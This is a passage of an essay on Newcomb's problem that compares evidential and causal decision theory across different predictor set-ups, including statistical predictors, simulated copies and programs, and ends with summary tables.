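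The problem also doesn't require perfect accuracy. The opening post of *Is Omega Impossible?* suggested that assuming an infallible predictor might be like assuming that 2 + 2 = 5, from which anything follows. Commenters replied that EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%, and that a reliable predictor is certainly possible if minds can be copied. Neal doesn't consider perfect predictors, partly because it is hard to see how an agent could be certain of facing one.

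### Why two-boxers need not imagine an unconnected guess

Defenders of CDT can also reject this account of their thinking. They can accept that the predictor examined this very agent and foresaw the choice correctly, and still say that taking the transparent box adds $1,000.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Gallow makes a similar point against Reuben Stern, who argues in the collection that EDT and CDT disagree mainly about the nature of choice. Gallow accepts that if agents have a way of choosing that the predictor can't foresee, EDT recommends using it to two-box, and that if every way of choosing is predictable, EDT recommends one-boxing. But CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. If the whole dispute were about predictability, CDT's recommendation would depend on it too.

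Under CDT, too, an agent should submit a one-boxing program, because doing so causes the engineer to fill the box. That doesn't settle what a person should do when the boxes are already in front of them. Burgess compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain by drinking. Burgess thinks both problems show that someone can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

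Some philosophers have thought that Newcomb problems are not decisions. Richard Jeffrey, who wanted decision theory to do without explicitly causal ideas, first tried to deal with these problems by requiring choices to be ratifiable, and later came to this view. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues against this later view and maintains that the valid arguments from ratifiability already presuppose causal decision theory.

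### Whether specifying the predictor removes the paradox

In his 2009 post, cousin_it claimed the paradox disappears once someone describes a concrete predictor. If the predictor sees the future through a time loop, the choice causes the contents of the box, so the agent should take one box. If it runs a copy of the agent, the agent might be that copy and should again take one box. He thought a predictor that scans the brain without simulating it was impossible, because the agent could use a second scanner to contradict its prediction. If only one such predictor could exist, such as God, he thought nobody could model it mathematically and there was nothing more to discuss.

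He added in the comments that each workable predictor makes part of the story false. With a time loop, the choice does affect whether the money is there. With a copy, the statement that the predictor has already made its prediction is false, at least when the copy hears it.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied that the method of prediction shouldn't concern the agent, because all that matters is that the predictor is usually right. Yudkowsky said that he assumed Omega used a scanner, but that his reasoning didn't depend on how the scanner worked. His argument for taking one box needed only the premise that Omega works out what he will decide and acts accordingly.

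Nesov's reply works for EDT only if the predictor is reliable about this particular agent, given everything the agent knows, including how the predictor works. A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* described a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. It might well do better than chance, since some people are honest, but an agent who knows how it works should say "one box" and then take both, which pays $1,001,000.

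The method matters to CDT for a different reason, which is that the agent's choice might affect the contents of the box. *Is Omega Impossible?* gives the suspicion of a trick as a reason to take one box. It compares Omega to a stage magician who seems to find a signed card in a sealed envelope but has really slipped it in through a slit. Suppose an agent assigns probability c to the contents depending on the choice in some such way, and probability 1 − c to the choice having no effect on them.

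CDT gain from one-boxing = c × 999,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If c is 1%, the gain is $9,000. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing only if the agent is at least 99.9% sure that nothing of the kind is going on. Neal stipulates that agents have strong enough evidence about the set-up to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken. This is reasonable, but some readers may not believe it when they imagine the scene, and they might then choose one box for reasons that a defender of CDT would accept.

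The main weakness of cousin_it's argument is that his list leaves out ordinary statistical prediction. Neal's predictor sorts people into groups, without seeing the future or running copies of them. Neal describes its mechanism in full, and EDT and CDT still give different answers.

### Bermúdez's challenge

Other critics think the problem is coherent but irrelevant to real decisions. Arif Ahmed, though he defends EDT, calls the version with a 90% accurate predictor a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. Mackie went further and thought that no conceivable situation could fit the whole story. Bermúdez doubts that Mackie considered every possibility, but he sees little point in inventing ever more elaborate explanations of the predictor's powers and instead examines real-life cases that others have proposed as Newcomb problems. According to thiagovscoelho, Bermúdez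 requires such a case to meet five conditions, which amount to the following in the version with boxes.

- Taking both boxes pays more than taking one, whichever forecast the predictor made.
- An agent who one-boxes as predicted gets more than an agent who two-boxes as predicted.
- The forecast is causally independent of the choice.
- The forecast is probabilistically dependent on the choice.
- EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing.

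Bermúdez's challenge to describe such a case in full is hard to meet because the agent's choice must be evidence about the forecast. As Gallow explains the view, agents in realistic cases can get all the readily available information about the forecast before they choose. They then learn nothing new about it from their choice, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

Voting is one of the more plausible real-life candidates for a Newcomb problem. Ahmed suggests that it can be one if voting is a nuisance, one vote is almost certain not to affect the result, and voters treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. He cites a 1992 Canadian referendum in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than those who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replies that the first group may have planned to vote Yes because they expected that side to win. He also doubts that staying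 at home is always the better option, since people may vote out of loyalty or duty.

Bermúdez's doubts concern particular cases, but thiagovscoelho argues that nobody could rationally believe they were in a Newcomb problem. The agent would have to know, without relying on evidence about what they will choose, that their choice will match the forecast. Either some mechanism fixes the choice whatever the agent thinks, in which case there is no decision, or deliberation makes a difference, in which case the agent can't know in advance that their choice will match the forecast.

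The second half of this argument is doubtful. Someone who photocopies a letter without reading it knows that the two pages match, but not what is written on them. Similarly, a machine can know that an exact copy of it has deliberated about the same problem from the same starting state. It can then infer that the two choices match before it knows what they are. Its own deliberation still produces its choice.

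### Joyce's and Neal's conditions

Gallow points out that contributors to the 2018 collection use "Newcomb's problem" to mean different things. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the agent should regard the choice as causing the earlier prediction. EDT and CDT would then agree, so the case would not be a Newcomb problem by Bermúdez's definition.

James Joyce's chapter in the collection sets out its own five conditions. In Gallow's summary, the agent must be certain that each possible act goes with a particular earlier brain state, and must believe that the prediction is correlated with that state. The other three, which Neal matches to conditions of his own, are that the predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates and can't change them afterwards, that the prediction is reliable for each act, and that the agent is free to reconsider.

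Neal considers the requirements about brain states too narrow, because a predictor might use someone's age or school grades instead. He adds several conditions that other writers usually leave unstated. The agents must be human beings, some must make each choice, and they must include people inclined to think carefully. They can't all be perfectly rational, because then they would all make the same choice and be trivial to predict. Most importantly, nothing the agent knows should change the probability, given either choice, that the prediction is correct. Neal allows small departures from the stated accuracy and accepts that a few unusual people may not meet every condition.

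The table applies the main conditions to a deterministic machine when the predictor runs an exact copy of it.

| Condition | Who requires it | Does the machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each choice goes with an earlier state that the forecast tracks | Joyce | Yes, if its starting state counts as a brain state |
| The agent is free to reconsider | Joyce, Neal | Yes, if freedom is compatible with determinism |
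| The forecast is reliable for each act, whatever the agent knows | Neal | Yes, if it can't work out its own choice in advance |
| The predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates | Joyce, Neal | Only if it is the original |
| The choice has no effect on the forecast | Bermúdez, Neal | Only if it is the original |
| EDT and CDT disagree | Bermúdez | Not if it might be the copy and cares about the original's money |
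| The agent is human | Neal | No |

Most of these failures arise because the predictor runs the copy, not because the agent is copyable and deterministic. When the predictor runs the copy, the agent can't be sure that its choice comes after the prediction, which is why Neal recommends one-boxing in a simulation case only "if one treats the scenario as legitimate".

This difficulty need not arise if the agent is a program. A predictor might prove from the program's code that it will take one box, without running it. Then there is no copy that the program could mistake itself for, and EDT and CDT disagree again, provided that the program can't carry out the same proof before it chooses. This case meets every condition in the table except that the agent be human. Neal includes that condition because he wants to know how people should choose, but there is no obvious reason to require it in a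 general theory of rational choice.

The final table shows what each theory recommends once the set-up is specified. The payoffs are the standard ones, and the agent cares only about the original's money. Except where noted in the table, the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, and its accuracy is well above the 50.05% threshold.

| Specification | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
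| The method is unknown, but the agent is sure that the choice can't affect the contents | Both boxes | One box |
| The predictor is 98% accurate overall, but only because it fills a few boxes at random and most people take both | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The predictor based its forecast on somebody unconnected with the agent | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The predictor believes whatever agents tell it, and the agent knows this and has said "one box" | Both boxes | Both boxes |
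| The agent submits a program before the predictor reads it and fills the boxes | Submit a one-boxing program | Submit a one-boxing program |
| The choice affects the contents, through time travel or a trapdoor | One box | One box |
| The agent thinks there is a 1% chance of such an effect | One box | One box |
| The predictor sorts people into groups, and the agent doesn't know their own group | Both boxes | One box |
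| The predictor sorts people into groups, and the agent knows their group and how often its members one-box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The predictor proves what a program will do without running it, and the program can't do the same | Both boxes | One box |
| The predictor runs an exact copy, and the agent can't tell whether they are the copy | One box | One box |
| The predictor runs a copy, and the agent knows they are the original but still expects the two choices to match | Both boxes | One box |
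| Both boxes are transparent | Both boxes | Both boxes |
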